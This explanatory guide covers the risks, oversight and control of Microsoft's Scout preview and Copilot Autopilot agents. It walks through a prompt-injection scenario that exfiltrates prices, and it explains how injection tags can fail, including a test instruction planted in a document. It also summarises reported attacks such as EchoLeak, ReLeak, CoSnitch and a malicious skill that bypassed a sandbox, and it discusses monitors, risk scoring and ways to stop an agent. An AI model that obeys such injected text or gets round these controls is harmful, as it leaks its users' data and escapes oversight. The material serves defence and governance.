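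Before approving a plan, the manager should ask the agent which messages it will send, and to whom, without showing the manager first. If the answer is vague, the goal is probably too broad. "Keep the software order on track" is easier to supervise than "stay on top of procurement" because the manager can list the people involved.

### Working through the night

The manager's heartbeat covers 45 of the 168 hours in a week. It overlaps with two hours of Wei's nine-hour working day and one hour of Sarah's. Autopilot keeps running in the cloud when the laptop is shut, so it can work throughout both of their working days.

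The call might be settled before the manager wakes up. Sarah writes at 18:05 that Friday doesn't suit her. Autopilot reads her message within minutes, or whenever it next checks, and asks Wei about Thursday. Wei answers at 2:30 Dublin time, and Autopilot books the call.

The same speed also lets a mistake affect more people. If the tentative event on Thursday was the manager's medical appointment, two people have rearranged their evenings or mornings around a call that can't take place. In heartbeat mode, Scout would have treated Thursday as busy and left the decision alone. Microsoft hasn't published corresponding rules for Autopilot, so a user can't assume that it treats tentative events as busy, skips actions that need approval or keeps its messages generic. If it reaches a step at 2:30 that needs the user's approval, it presumably waits or works on something else in the meantime.

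Until those rules are public, the manager can write their own into the goal: treat tentative events as busy, include no prices in messages, and leave anything written between 18:00 and 9:00 as a draft. The agent may not follow these instructions as reliably as it would a setting, so they are worth testing. The manager can put a tentative event in the only free slot one evening and check the next morning whether the agent left it alone.

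If a task needs a file stored only on the manager's laptop, the agent probably can't continue it while the laptop is off, so any files it needs overnight should be in OneDrive or SharePoint.

### Whose instructions count in a Teams conversation

Microsoft suggests that users mention Autopilot in a Teams thread to have it draft a decision document or book a meeting with the group. In one demonstration, Autopilot does both after a single mention.

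The agent takes instructions from its owner in such a thread. According to rquickenden, colleagues can also address it if the owner wants them to. But Microsoft hasn't said which of their requests the agent will carry out, or what it does when a colleague's request conflicts with the owner's goal. The invitation to "@mention it" is addressed to the owner, and the November description doesn't confirm that a mention by someone else has the same effect.

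According to Microsoft, the Scout preview marks Teams messages, emails and web pages as untrusted and treats them as data rather than instructions. When Sarah writes that she is free on Thursday, Scout may use that information, but only the manager can tell it to move the call. Autopilot can't follow quite the same rule if colleagues are to give it work by mentioning it, because it would have to treat at least some messages from people other than its owner as requests.

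Other agents of this type are open to more people. Each of the custom agents that Baeke describes has one manager, but colleagues can also give it work, even in a comment in a Word document. Those built in Copilot Studio accept only internal users, and each uses one memory for everyone it works with. If Sarah tells such an agent that she may leave the project in September, it might mention this when Wei asks who will be available in the autumn. It isn't known whether Copilot Autopilot keeps its memories of different colleagues separate.

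Whether a colleague should be able to ask an agent for something depends on what the request would commit the agent's owner to. If Wei asks the manager's agent to turn the thread into a draft decision document, the worst outcome is a bad draft and some wasted credits, which presumably come out of the manager's allowance. Requests to book the manager's time or agree to a deadline or price should go back to the manager, because the others in the thread will reasonably take the agent's answer as the manager's. Only the manager should be able to change the agent's goal, for example by telling it to stop chasing the finance director.

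The owner can put this division into the goal, but should test whether the agent follows it. In a test thread, a colleague asks the agent for a draft, then asks it to book an hour with its owner, then tells it to drop one of its tasks. The agent should write the draft, ask the owner about the booking, and refuse to drop the task. The owner should be offline during the test, since colleagues are most likely to turn to the agent when they can't reach the owner.

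## How Scout can go wrong

The Dublin manager can decide which colleagues may give an agent work, but has little control over who sends email. If the agent reads the inbox, a stranger can send an email that it mistakes for an instruction. This attack, called prompt injection, could do the most damage, but ordinary failures will probably be more common. Scout may interpret a request too broadly, rely on an old file, apply an outdated preference, or follow faulty instructions that the user added.

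As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of attacks on the Scout preview or Copilot Autopilot, or of security flaws specific to either. This is weak evidence that they are safe, since access to the preview is restricted and Autopilot had been available to Frontier customers for less than three weeks. The closest evidence comes from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads the same mailboxes and files. Researchers found several serious flaws in that product in 2025 and 2026.

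### How prompt injection works

When the manager asks Scout to summarise the morning's email, Scout's language model receives its standing instructions, the manager's request and the emails, all as text. Only the instructions and the request should determine what it does, but the emails are also in ordinary language, so the model has to work out which sentences are commands.

An attack on the manager might go like this:

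1. Someone outside the firm sends what looks like a supplier's newsletter. It also contains an instruction to collect the firm's prices and send them to an outside address.
2. The manager asks Scout for a summary of unread email, and Scout reads the newsletter with the rest.
3. The model mistakes the instruction for part of the task. It searches for prices, which the manager's account may read.
4. Scout drafts an email containing the prices. Because sending needs approval, it shows the manager a preview.
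5. The manager doesn't recognise the recipient and chooses "Deny".

The firm's access rules don't prevent any of this, because Scout only opens files that the manager is allowed to open. The manager can stop the email by reading the approval prompt, but if the manager had chosen "Always allow" for email, Scout might already have sent the prices.

Microsoft compares the tools in customer-built Copilot Studio agents to the ability to run code. An agent chooses its tools based on ordinary language, so an attacker who can influence its plan can indirectly trigger any action the tools allow. The comparison is literally true of the Scout preview, which has a tool that runs commands on the user's computer.

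### Why tagging lowers the risk without removing it

Microsoft's main published defence for the preview is the tagging of emails, web pages and Teams messages as data, not instructions.

Microsoft doesn't explain how the tags work. Typically, the software puts markers around outside text before the model receives it, and the model has standing instructions not to obey anything between them. This should stop many crude attempts to plant instructions in that text, because the model no longer has to infer from the wording alone where the user's request ends and an email begins.

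But the model that reads the email also has to follow the tag, and models don't always follow their instructions, so some wording in an email may get the model to ignore the tag. Permissions are more reliable, because if the manager's account can't open the payroll folder, no wording in an email will open it.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each malicious email has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* emails works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Microsoft's documentation gives no failure rate for Scout's tagging, so these rates are invented:

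| Chance that one email works | Chance that at least one of 100 works |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

A defence that stops 99% of attempts would therefore be poor protection against a patient attacker. Heartbeat may make this worse, because if it runs every 15 minutes, Scout could read the same unread email 36 times in a day. A model can respond differently each time, so an instruction it ignores at 9:00 might still work at 9:15.

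Tags don't help against false information, either. Someone impersonating Sarah could write that Thursday's call has moved to Friday. That email contains no instruction, and Scout could treat it strictly as data and still block the wrong hour. The manager has to check the sender, as with any other email.

The software also has to identify which text comes from outside. Microsoft's list doesn't mention shared documents, or the descriptions that agents read to learn how to use tools on Model Context Protocol servers. In its June guidance on securing agents, Microsoft (2026) describes how an outsider who maintains such a tool can redirect an agent by changing the tool's description. In that scenario, every step looks legitimate as the agent queries a company database with an analyst's permissions and sends data to a server that the company had approved. Microsoft concludes that the agent can't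 tell its owner's instruction from one that a maintainer inserted.

A firm can use a harmless test to check whether Scout follows instructions in shared documents. A colleague adds a line to a document asking any AI system that reads it to end its summary with the word "harbour", and the manager then asks Scout for a summary. If the summary ends with "harbour", Scout followed the instruction. If it doesn't, the firm has learned much less, because a real attacker would try other wordings.

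The most important controls don't depend on the model's judgement. If the browser is turned off, nothing in an email can make Scout use it. Requiring approval for every message prevents a hijacked agent from sending one without a person's consent.

Microsoft's November description of Copilot Autopilot doesn't mention prompt injection. Autopilot may have the same defences as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which include classifiers, separate models that try to detect and block injected instructions. Recent attacks show how far a firm can rely on these classifiers.

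### What attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot suggest

The best-known early case is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim found in January 2025. An attacker only had to send an email. Copilot read it, followed the instructions in it and pulled sensitive data from internal files. According to Fortune (2025), it then hid where the instructions came from, so the user couldn't trace what had happened. Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Aim's Gruss thought that was long, but partly attributed the delay to how new this kind of flaw was.

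In June 2026, the security company Varonis showed how to chain three bugs in Copilot into an attack called SearchLeak. According to *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026), a single click put data in the inbox, OneDrive and SharePoint at risk.

On 3 December, the researchers who had found EchoLeak, now at Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks, named ReLeak, that needed no click. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the malicious email could sit unread until the user asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot then retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions in it. The data left through images, files that Copilot created, or the tool Copilot uses to run code. Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the three attacks.

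Microsoft 365 Copilot's tool for running code was documented as having no outside connection, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that this block failed. So even a control outside the model can fail if the software enforcing it has a flaw.

Cato knows of no real attacks that used ReLeak, and Microsoft has fixed all three flaws on its own servers. It fixed the last one on 15 November, between 87 and 109 days after Cato reported it and two days before Autopilot reached Frontier customers. Nobody has published a test of whether the same attacks would have worked on Autopilot. A similar flaw in the Scout preview could take longer to fix, because every computer might need an update.

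ReLeak also exposes a gap in approval prompts, which cover only the ways of sending information out that designers know about, while attackers look for others. Scout asks before it sends an email because its designers knew that email could leak information. Displaying an image can leak information too, but few people would think of it as sending something, and a product that asked for approval every time would be unbearable.

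Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the underlying danger as a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The Scout preview can easily have all of these at once, but a user can weaken each of them:

| Condition | Where it arises in the Scout preview | How to weaken it |
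|---|---|---|
| Private data | Mailbox, files, saved memories | Connect only what the task needs |
| An attacker's text | Email from outside, web pages, downloaded instructions | Use heartbeat for the calendar and leave email to conversations |
| A way out | Email, browser, commands, connected servers | Turn off the browser and commands, and approve each message |

Turning off the browser and commands is the easiest choice for most project managers. Autopilot is harder to restrict this way. Microsoft presents it as an agent that reads the inbox, works in web apps and writes to colleagues, so all three conditions are part of its normal use. A firm can still leave automatic approval off and keep Autopilot out of the mailboxes where a leak would do the most damage.

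### Instructions that Scout reads too broadly

Microsoft warns that Scout may misinterpret ambiguous or overly broad instructions. For example, the manager types, "Clear Monday morning, I have a dentist's appointment." The manager means three internal meetings, but the instruction could also cover a call that a client arranged and two hours reserved for a report.

Scout could reasonably take "clear" to cover everything. It needs approval to decline the client's call, so the manager can refuse. But it may delete the reserved hours without approval, and the manager might not notice until Tuesday, when the report is late.

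A better instruction would be, "Decline Monday's internal meetings before 13:00. Leave client calls and my own blocks alone, and show me the list first." Asking for the list is the most useful part, because the user can catch a misunderstanding before Scout changes anything.

Scout can also pass a misreading on to its sub-agents. Microsoft says Scout launches these helpers for large tasks, and that they work in the background from their own instructions and report back when they finish. If Scout has misunderstood the request, the instructions it writes for them will probably contain the same mistake, and several sub-agents may act on it before the manager sees a result.

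Long tasks can fail even when the instruction is clear. Microsoft notes that tasks with many dependent steps may not complete as expected. If Scout got each step right 98% of the time, and one error spoiled the result, a 5-step task would succeed about 90% of the time and a 20-step task about 67%. The 98% is a made-up figure, and the calculation ignores that Scout can sometimes notice and correct an error. Splitting a long task into parts lets the user check each part before the next one depends on it.

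With Autopilot, the user sets a goal instead of giving an instruction, and an ambiguity in the goal can affect weeks of work. Before approving the plan, the manager should check it for people and systems unrelated to the goal.

### Wrong, old and missing information

Scout can give wrong answers because the sources it uses are wrong. Microsoft says this is more likely when the data is incomplete or out of date.

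For example, the supplier's written offer for the €12,000 software order is in the manager's inbox, but on Monday the supplier phoned the finance team and raised the price to €13,500. When the finance director asks whether the price is still €12,000, Scout finds the offer and drafts a reply that says yes. The preview looks correct because it has the right recipient, answers the question and matches a genuine document.

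An approval prompt catches a wrong number only if the manager already doubts it. It helps to ask Scout to name the source and its date with every figure, because a manager is more likely to check "€12,000, from the offer of 3 July" than "€12,000" alone. For prices and deadlines, the manager should open the source before sending.

If the manager sends the wrong price, the mistake becomes harder to find. The mailbox then contains two messages that give €12,000, one of them recent, and they will appear to confirm the price the next time Scout searches for it. The manager should correct the error in the same email thread, so that a later search is likely to find the correction too.

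Tight permissions can make this kind of error more likely. If the finance team saves the new offer in a folder that the manager can't open, Scout can't open it either, and can't detect that a newer document exists. Oversharing is the bigger danger, so this doesn't justify opening the folder to everyone. But somebody who relies on Scout for prices needs access to the current price list, or should ask the person who has it.

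### Memories that no longer fit

Scout saves memories without being asked. Some may be useful, such as Sarah's preference for calls at 7:00 her time, but Scout can also mistake a temporary arrangement for a general rule. If a manager asks it in July to keep Wednesday mornings free for a report, Scout might still be declining Wednesday meetings in October, even though the report was finished in August.

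The preview's developers knew that an assistant's memory can become outdated. In an interview in Command Line, a Microsoft publication, Omar Shahine recalls telling ChatGPT that his children were 17 and 13. A year later, it still had the same ages. Jakob Werner, who built the desktop version, designed its memory to keep information that Scout uses repeatedly and gradually lose information it rarely uses.

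Fading keeps the memory from filling up with trivia, but how often Scout uses a memory is a poor guide to whether it is still true. Scout would consult the rule about Wednesdays every time it schedules a meeting, so the rule would get stronger even after it stopped being correct. A preference that matters once a year, such as avoiding calls in the week of the annual audit, could fade before Scout needs it, so the manager should put that week in the calendar.

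Deleting a memory in the settings may not be enough, because Scout can also search past conversations and might find the July request again. It's safer to delete the memory and then tell Scout the current rule. Temporary requests should include an end date.

Outsiders can also try to plant text in the agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, an attack that Varonis published in August. CoSnitch used malicious links and false entries in Copilot's persistent memory to get around its safeguards. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. An attack through memory is worse than one through a single email because the planted text can affect conversations long after the user has deleted the message.

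To defend against this, the Scout preview treats a memory as data and asks the user before acting on it if the memory's recorded origin is an external source, such as an email. That should work well as long as the record is right. But Scout might read an email during a conversation, draw a conclusion from it and save the conclusion as something it learned from the conversation. Microsoft doesn't explain how Scout classifies such a memory. Users should therefore check all of Scout's memories now and then, not only those marked as external.

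Autopilot has its own memory too, but Microsoft's November description doesn't explain how users can inspect or correct it.

### Skills and imported automations

A skill is a set of written instructions for a particular kind of work. Microsoft supplies some with the app, such as those for Word documents and spreadsheets. Users can add others by creating a folder with a text file that contains a description and the instructions. Scout finds the file automatically and uses it in later conversations when it seems relevant.

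In Microsoft's example, a skill called "weekly-report" reviews the past week's sent emails, calendar events and completed tasks, and writes a summary by project. If a manager copies this skill and has emailed about a colleague's dismissal that week, it will review those emails too, because nothing in it excludes them. A summary that draws on them may then go to the whole team. The manager can prevent this by listing the projects that belong in the report.

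If the description of a weekly report skill is too general, such as "helps with reports", Scout may also apply the weekly format to an incident report or a budget. The conversation shows which skills Scout has loaded, so the cause is easy to find. In the settings, the user can turn off skills that come with the app. To disable a custom skill, the user can move its folder out of the skills directory and start a new conversation.

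Skills in the local folder stay on one computer, while those in the "workspace" folder sync across the user's devices, so it makes sense to try a new skill in the local folder first.

Microsoft doesn't validate custom skills. A skill from the internet is riskier than an email from a stranger because tagging doesn't apply to it in the same way. Scout is supposed to distrust instructions in emails but follow those in skills, so installing a skill gives its author some of the user's authority over the agent.

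PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a test in which a user asked Cowork, Copilot's feature for long tasks, to compare two documents with a skill from the internet. The skill produced the comparison, but a script that came with it also connected to the researchers' server, which let them read emails, files and chat history. Cowork's closed-off environment should have blocked the connection, and pressing the stop button didn't end the attack. PromptArmor told Microsoft on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with the flaw.

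The user in the test got exactly the result they asked for, so they had no reason to suspect anything. Checking a skill's output is therefore a good way to find mistakes, but it won't reveal malice. Someone has to read the skill and any scripts with it before installation. Most project managers can't judge a script, so a firm would do better to keep a small collection of skills that its technical staff have checked. The same rule should apply to Autopilot, which also uses skills and plugins.

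Imported automations carry a similar risk, and they run without anybody starting them. An honest author may have written one for different working hours, a different folder structure or a team channel that the manager's firm doesn't have. The stricter policy for background work should stop many unwanted actions, but an automation can still produce a wrong summary every Monday. Before turning on an imported automation, the manager should read its instruction, change the names and times, and set it to run once. Its history then shows what it did.

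### Objections to an agent that is always reading

In *Microsoft Scout Autonomous Agent Expands Attack Surface Across Microsoft 365*, Bansal objects to giving Scout persistent access with little supervision. An agent that can reach email, calendars, chats and outside systems at any time gives attackers more opportunities for injection and data theft. Bansal recommends that security teams treat Scout as high-risk and set up careful governance before deploying it widely.

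This objection is sound, and ReLeak strengthens it. A chat assistant reads a malicious email only when a user's question happens to retrieve it, whereas heartbeat may read every new message within 15 minutes. Bansal's complaint that Scout has limited deployment controls is less convincing, because an administrator must complete several steps before anyone can sign in and can restrict the preview to 20 people.

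Scout also poses a privacy problem that doesn't need an attacker. When Wei writes to the manager that Tuesdays are difficult because of medical treatment, Wei expects only the manager to read it, but Scout may save the information as a scheduling preference. Autopilot goes further and maps its user's collaborators and work patterns during setup. Neither product appears to ask those collaborators for permission, and Wei may not know that the manager uses an agent.

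Microsoft's main response is to contain the risks with the access limits, approval requirements and data protections promised in its launch post. In Command Line, Werner says the team had to make sure that an agent wouldn't cancel a meeting and send its user's personal information to everyone on the email chain. He believes such risks can be contained without restricting the agent so much that it becomes useless.

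The same interview describes how Microsoft wants to make OpenClaw's code safe for companies. Software packages come through a supply chain that Microsoft curates and signs. The system checks every tool call, model request and network connection. It treats the agent's container as untrusted and keeps identity, access tokens and policy outside it. This is a good design because an attacker who takes over the agent still can't rewrite its rules. But the agent can still misuse an action the rules allow, and signed packages don't protect against a skill the user downloads. It's also unclear how much of this design applies to the desktop preview, which can run commands directly on an employee's computer.

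By October, Microsoft was recommending more caution about agents in general. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* that Microsoft advises companies to treat agents as insiders. Microsoft is adding controls that grant access for one task at a time and tighten it when an agent's behaviour looks risky. Limiting access to one task would answer much of Bansal's objection, but that's hard to do when the agent's task is to keep watching the inbox.

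None of these replies deals with Wei's email. Containment limits where the information can go but doesn't settle whether software should read and remember it. A firm can at least tell its employees who uses an agent and what the agent reads. It can also ask pilot users to delete memories about other people's health or family. If the manager mainly wants help with scheduling, a standing instruction that covers only the calendar would usually keep the agent from reading Wei's emails.

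### Symptoms and first remedies

The remedies below are for the Scout preview unless the row mentions Autopilot. Reading the conversation or the heartbeat log usually helps confirm the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scout tries to write to a stranger, or opens files unrelated to the task | Prompt injection | Deny the action, pause Scout, turn off heartbeat and show security staff the messages it had read |
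| Scout changes more than the user intended | A vague instruction | Pause it, undo what you can, and repeat the request with clear limits |
| A long task ends early or skips a part | Too many dependent steps | Split the task and check each part |
| A draft contains an old price or date | An outdated or missing source | Ask for the source and its date, then check with the person responsible |
| Scout keeps applying a rule that has ended | An old memory | Delete the memory and state the current rule |
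| Scout relies on a "fact" that nobody in the firm recognises | A memory from an email or web page | Check the memory's origin, delete it and tell security staff |
| Documents suddenly have the wrong format or include unrelated material | A custom skill with a broad description or instruction | See which skills loaded, and remove the faulty one |
| A task runs at odd hours or refers to unknown channels | An imported automation | Disable it and read its instruction |
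| Autopilot contacts people the user didn't expect | A broad goal, possibly with automatic approval on | Narrow the goal and ask an administrator to check the approval setting |

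## Reviewing what Scout did and stopping it

To correct a mistake, somebody has to find out what Scout did, and may have to stop it first. The Scout preview shows its user individual actions in fair detail. Administrators see less because the preview's work appears under the employee's name. Copilot Autopilot has its own identity, which should help, but the reports Microsoft has described for it mostly show totals.

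### What users can check in the preview

The conversation is the best place to start, because Scout shows its steps there as it works. The user can also open an action's technical details there before approving it. Work that Scout gives to sub-agents is harder to follow, because Microsoft doesn't say whether the conversation shows their individual steps.

Background work is recorded in two separate panels. According to Microsoft's guide, the Automations panel keeps a history of past runs and their results, while the Heartbeat panel lists recent runs, and selecting one shows the full details of what Scout did and when. Microsoft doesn't say how far back the Heartbeat list goes. When Heartbeat runs every 15 minutes, the list fills up quickly, so it's safer for anyone looking into a problem to copy the relevant entry straight away.

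Stored memories and their recorded origins can help explain why Scout did something.

Users can also ask Scout, for example, "What did I work on last week?" This is quick, but the language model writes the answer and may leave something out, so it's better to use the answer to find the right conversation and read it. The Sent Items folder and the calendar are useful too, because Outlook keeps them whatever Scout reports.

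### What administrators can check

In its launch post, Microsoft promised to remove credentials from Scout's logs. Otherwise, anyone who found a working credential in a log could use it to act as the agent.

The preview almost certainly uses the employee's account, so when Scout sends an email for the Dublin manager, the audit record will name the manager, as it would if the manager had sent it by hand. The only difference may be the app behind the request, which Microsoft 365 audit records often identify. An administrator can check by having a pilot user send one email by hand and another through Scout, then comparing the two records.

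Purview keeps separate records of what administrators do to agents. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would log actions such as deploying an agent, updating it or changing its settings. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) lists the agent's name, its type and the administrator's ID among the details recorded. Purview keeps these records for up to 180 days, or 365 with an E5 licence. Reviewers can use them to help establish who made an agent available, but not to explain an email that the agent sent.

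Agent 365 comes closest to giving a full account of an agent's work. For agents that organisations connect from other companies' platforms, Microsoft says Agent 365 can show what the agent was asked, what it did, which models and tools it called, and whether it succeeded, though this depends on the platform. Copilot Autopilot has its identity in Agent 365, so it may well get similar records, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed how detailed they would be.

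### Records of actions and usage statistics

Microsoft's product page for Agent 365 lists audit and logging, which cover an agent's actions and interactions, separately from analytics, which cover measures such as speed, quality and return on investment. The Autopilot pages in the admin center belong with the analytics because they show usage, spending and the most-used tools.

Suppose these pages show that the manager's agent used 900 credits last week and called its calendar tool 60 times, twice as often as the week before. An administrator can't tell from these figures that one of the calls invited Wei to a meeting at 22:00. A harmful action can also use very few credits, such as sending one email to the wrong person.

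| What someone needs to know | Scout preview | Copilot Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did, as its user sees it | Conversation, heartbeat log and automation history | Its messages and the items it leaves for review; it is unclear what else |
| What the agent did, as an administrator sees it | Ordinary audit records under the employee's name | Records under the agent's identity, in unknown detail |
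| How much the agent was used | GitHub's billing | Usage, spending and most-used tools |

### Tracing a disputed invitation

This example is invented and uses the Scout preview. On Tuesday 6 October, Wei complains about an invitation to a project call that Friday at 22:00 Singapore time. The invitation came from the Dublin manager, who doesn't remember choosing that time.

1. **When was it sent, and from which account?** Wei's copy of the invitation shows the manager's address and a time of 16:50 on Monday in Dublin. It can't show whether the manager or Scout sent it.
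2. **Did Scout send it?** An administrator finds the audit record for 16:50. It names the manager, but the app it identifies is Scout and not Outlook. Without that detail, the investigation would have to rely on Scout's own records.
3. **Which task was it part of?** The manager finds nothing at 16:50 in the heartbeat log or the automation history, but does find a conversation from Monday afternoon that begins, "Set up a call with Sarah and Wei this week." If the manager had deleted it, the trail would probably end here.
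4. **Who approved it?** The conversation shows a prompt at 16:49 and the manager's approval. If the manager had chosen "Always allow" some months earlier, there would have been no prompt. The permission would still be in the settings, but Microsoft doesn't mention a record of when a user added it.
5. **Why 22:00?** Scout's list of memories includes "Wei can take calls until 23:00", which it inferred from a session. A search of past conversations leads back to July, when Wei offered to stay up late for one call. Scout had saved the offer as a general rule.

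The last step is the most likely to fail. Scout may have changed or lost the memory by the time anyone looks, and the calendars it read on Monday may be different by Tuesday. The exact text the model received went outside Microsoft 365, where the firm can't search for it. The manager could ask Scout why it chose 22:00, but the model would write that explanation afterwards, and it could be plausible but wrong.

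The manager can delete the memory, tell Scout when Wei actually works, and move the call. The manager also approved the invitation, so it would help to have Scout show everyone's local time in future drafts.

With Copilot Autopilot, the second step should be easier if the invitation comes from the agent's own account. The later steps could be much harder. The relevant instruction might be a goal from several weeks ago, the agent might not have asked for approval, and Microsoft hasn't explained how users can inspect the agent's memory.

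A firm can rehearse an investigation during its pilot. One user has the agent send a harmless invitation, and a week later someone who wasn't involved tries to explain it from the records. If they can only establish that the agent sent it, the firm won't be able to investigate a real complaint properly.

### Ways of stopping Scout, fastest first

Denying a prompt blocks only one action. To stop the whole task, or work that needs no approval, there are several options:

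| Method | When it takes effect | What it may not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the computer from the internet | Almost at once | A command already running on the computer |
| Tell Scout to stop | When Scout reaches the message | Whatever it does before then |
| Turn off heartbeat or disable an automation | Before the next run | A run already in progress |
| Switch off a tool group | Probably at Scout's next step or in a new conversation | Email and calendar actions, which use other tools |
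| Withdraw access | Possibly hours later | A session in which the user has already signed in |

Microsoft says users who want to pause or stop Scout can send it a message. But Scout queues messages and processes them in order, so if the manager types "Invite the finance team too" and then "Stop", Scout may invite the finance team first. Microsoft also says Scout adjusts its approach when a follow-up message changes direction, which suggests it can read messages in the middle of a task, but doesn't say how long this takes.

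A more basic problem with stopping an agent by message is that the language model has to read the request and act on it, and the model may be the part that has gone wrong. Disconnecting the computer works even then, because Scout has to reach the model to determine its next step.

When the connection returns, though, Scout resumes automatically, so a user who turns off the Wi-Fi to stop it may restart the problem by reconnecting. Quitting the app before reconnecting should help, but Microsoft doesn't say what happens to an unfinished task when the app reopens. The pilot is a good time to test this with a harmless task, such as asking Scout to create 50 empty files.

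Disabling an automation is better than deleting it because its history stays available for the investigation. The user can turn off Heartbeat in a similar way, and even at the shortest interval has up to 15 minutes to do so before the next run.

Withdrawing access is thorough but slow. Microsoft mentions the three-hour delay in Frontier changes only for turning features on, but turning them off may take as long. A heartbeat that runs every 15 minutes can run 12 more times in three hours. Microsoft also enforces access at sign-in, so an employee who is already signed in might be able to keep using Scout even longer.

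In an emergency, an administrator can instead disable the employee's account or end its sessions in Entra. That also locks the employee out of email. Some access already granted can last for another hour or so, so disconnecting the laptop is still quickest if it is within reach.

None of this works for Copilot Autopilot, which keeps running in the cloud when the laptop is off. An administrator can remove its access or block its identity, and this won't lock out the employee if the agent has a separate account. Before pilot users set a first goal, they should find out how to pause the agent, and the administrator should test how quickly a block takes effect.

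### The configuration check for OpenClaw

The check that Microsoft is contributing to OpenClaw is meant to catch problems that are visible before an agent does anything. For example, an administrator may have meant to require approval for every command but left automatic approval on for one computer.

Microsoft calls the check "policy conformance" and promises an "audit-ready answer", meaning one the organisation can show to an auditor. In the example, the policy would require approval for every command, so the computer with automatic approval would fail the check.

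A check like this is more dependable than asking each employee about their settings, but it only examines the configuration. Wei's late invitation would have passed, since Scout had the right permissions and asked for approval. The result also depends on how good the requirements are, and it can become outdated as soon as somebody changes a setting.

Microsoft describes the check as being for organisations that run OpenClaw themselves. It doesn't say that customers can use it on the Scout preview or on Copilot Autopilot. A firm that uses only Microsoft's products benefits indirectly at best, and still has to review its Intune policies and users' permissions in other ways.

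### Reducing an agent's access as its risk rises

In October, Microsoft announced controls that can restrict an agent while it is working. According to *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), they are part of Microsoft 365 E7, a subscription for large organisations, and Project Perception, a security system that uses AI agents. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes how they work.

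Microsoft's tools first search employees' computers for agents. They detect 60 types, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. Microsoft is also extending Entra so that these agents can have their own identities. Each agent then gets a risk score based on signals from identity, device, cloud and network tools. The score rises when the agent's behaviour departs from what its user or organisation intended.

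The restrictions become stricter as the score rises. The system may first restrict the agent to reading. It can also hold actions with serious consequences until a person approves them. At the highest level of risk, it isolates or shuts down the environment in which the agent runs.

The read-only stage is a clear improvement on the controls available earlier in the year. In March, Microsoft explained that Conditional Access could only allow or refuse an agent's request for an access token, so an administrator who distrusted an agent had to cut it off completely or leave it alone. Read-only access is much easier to impose on suspicion alone, because the agent can still prepare drafts while somebody investigates.

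The score should work best on unusual behaviour, such as an agent sending the finance director the same reminder 18 times in an afternoon or suddenly opening hundreds of salary records. It probably wouldn't change after a single invitation sent at a bad hour, because that looks like ordinary work. Read-only access can also cause harm, since some of the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data without sending an email.

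An agent could also look compromised when it is doing what its user asked, such as contacting 40 suppliers on the last day of a tender. PowerDMARC, a security company, recommends first running a blocking policy in "report-only" mode, which records what the policy would have blocked without blocking it.

Firms also have to set up the protection, because Microsoft warns that without a Conditional Access policy, Entra allows every token request from an agent by default. Microsoft offers a ready-made policy that blocks agents with a high risk score. But a policy for agent identities doesn't cover the separate user accounts that some agents have, so a firm may need another policy for those accounts. These protections come with Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7, so a firm with only Copilot licences may not have them. Entra keeps the evidence behind a risk score for up to 90 days, and a firm has to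 export it to keep it longer.

The policy for risky agents probably doesn't cover the Scout preview. According to PowerDMARC, that policy applies only to agents with their own identity, and an agent that acts with a user's permissions needs rules aimed at the user. Such a rule could stop Scout, but it would also stop the employee. This may change as Microsoft gives identities to agents on employees' computers. Scout isn't among the examples Riley names, so an administrator should check whether it appears in the list of agents found on the pilot laptops.

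Copilot Autopilot is a much better fit because it has its own identity. But the risk score only moved to preview in November, and Microsoft hasn't published the thresholds or said how quickly a restriction takes effect. A firm shouldn't rely on the score to catch an agent mid-task.

### Nadella's case for treating models as insider risks

The October controls follow an argument that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made nine days earlier in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He starts from the fact that engineers can trace the behaviour of traditional software to particular code, but can't do this with an AI model. Companies are nevertheless giving models access to sensitive data and letting them take important actions.

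Nadella therefore wants companies to treat models as they treat powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control even if they mean no harm. The rules about what a model can access and do should be kept outside the model, where it can't change them. Every meaningful action should leave evidence that people can read and nobody can alter, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

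The case for outside controls is strong, and Wei's invitation illustrates it. The audit record in the second step is useful because Scout doesn't write it. Scout's own explanation is much less useful because it comes from the model under investigation. By Nadella's standard, the preview does reasonably well on permissions and approval prompts. It does badly on stopping Scout, because the documented method is to send the model a message. Microsoft also doesn't say that the heartbeat log is protected against changes, and the user may be able to delete session history from OneDrive.

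The comparison with employees has limits. A company can ask an employee what happened and expect them to remember, and an employee who sends a careless email will usually be more careful next time. Agents also work much faster than employees, and even perfect records of thousands of heartbeat runs are of little use if nobody reads them. More detailed records would contain more of what colleagues write to each other, including Wei's medical appointments.

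Software will have to do much of the reading, but Nadella warns that having one opaque model watch another only creates "nested black boxes". Microsoft's October release still includes Guardian Agents, which investigate when an agent's risk score changes and can restrict that agent on their own. Riley reports that people still control the policies and approval rules. That division is sensible as long as a person can also see why a Guardian Agent acted and reverse its decision.

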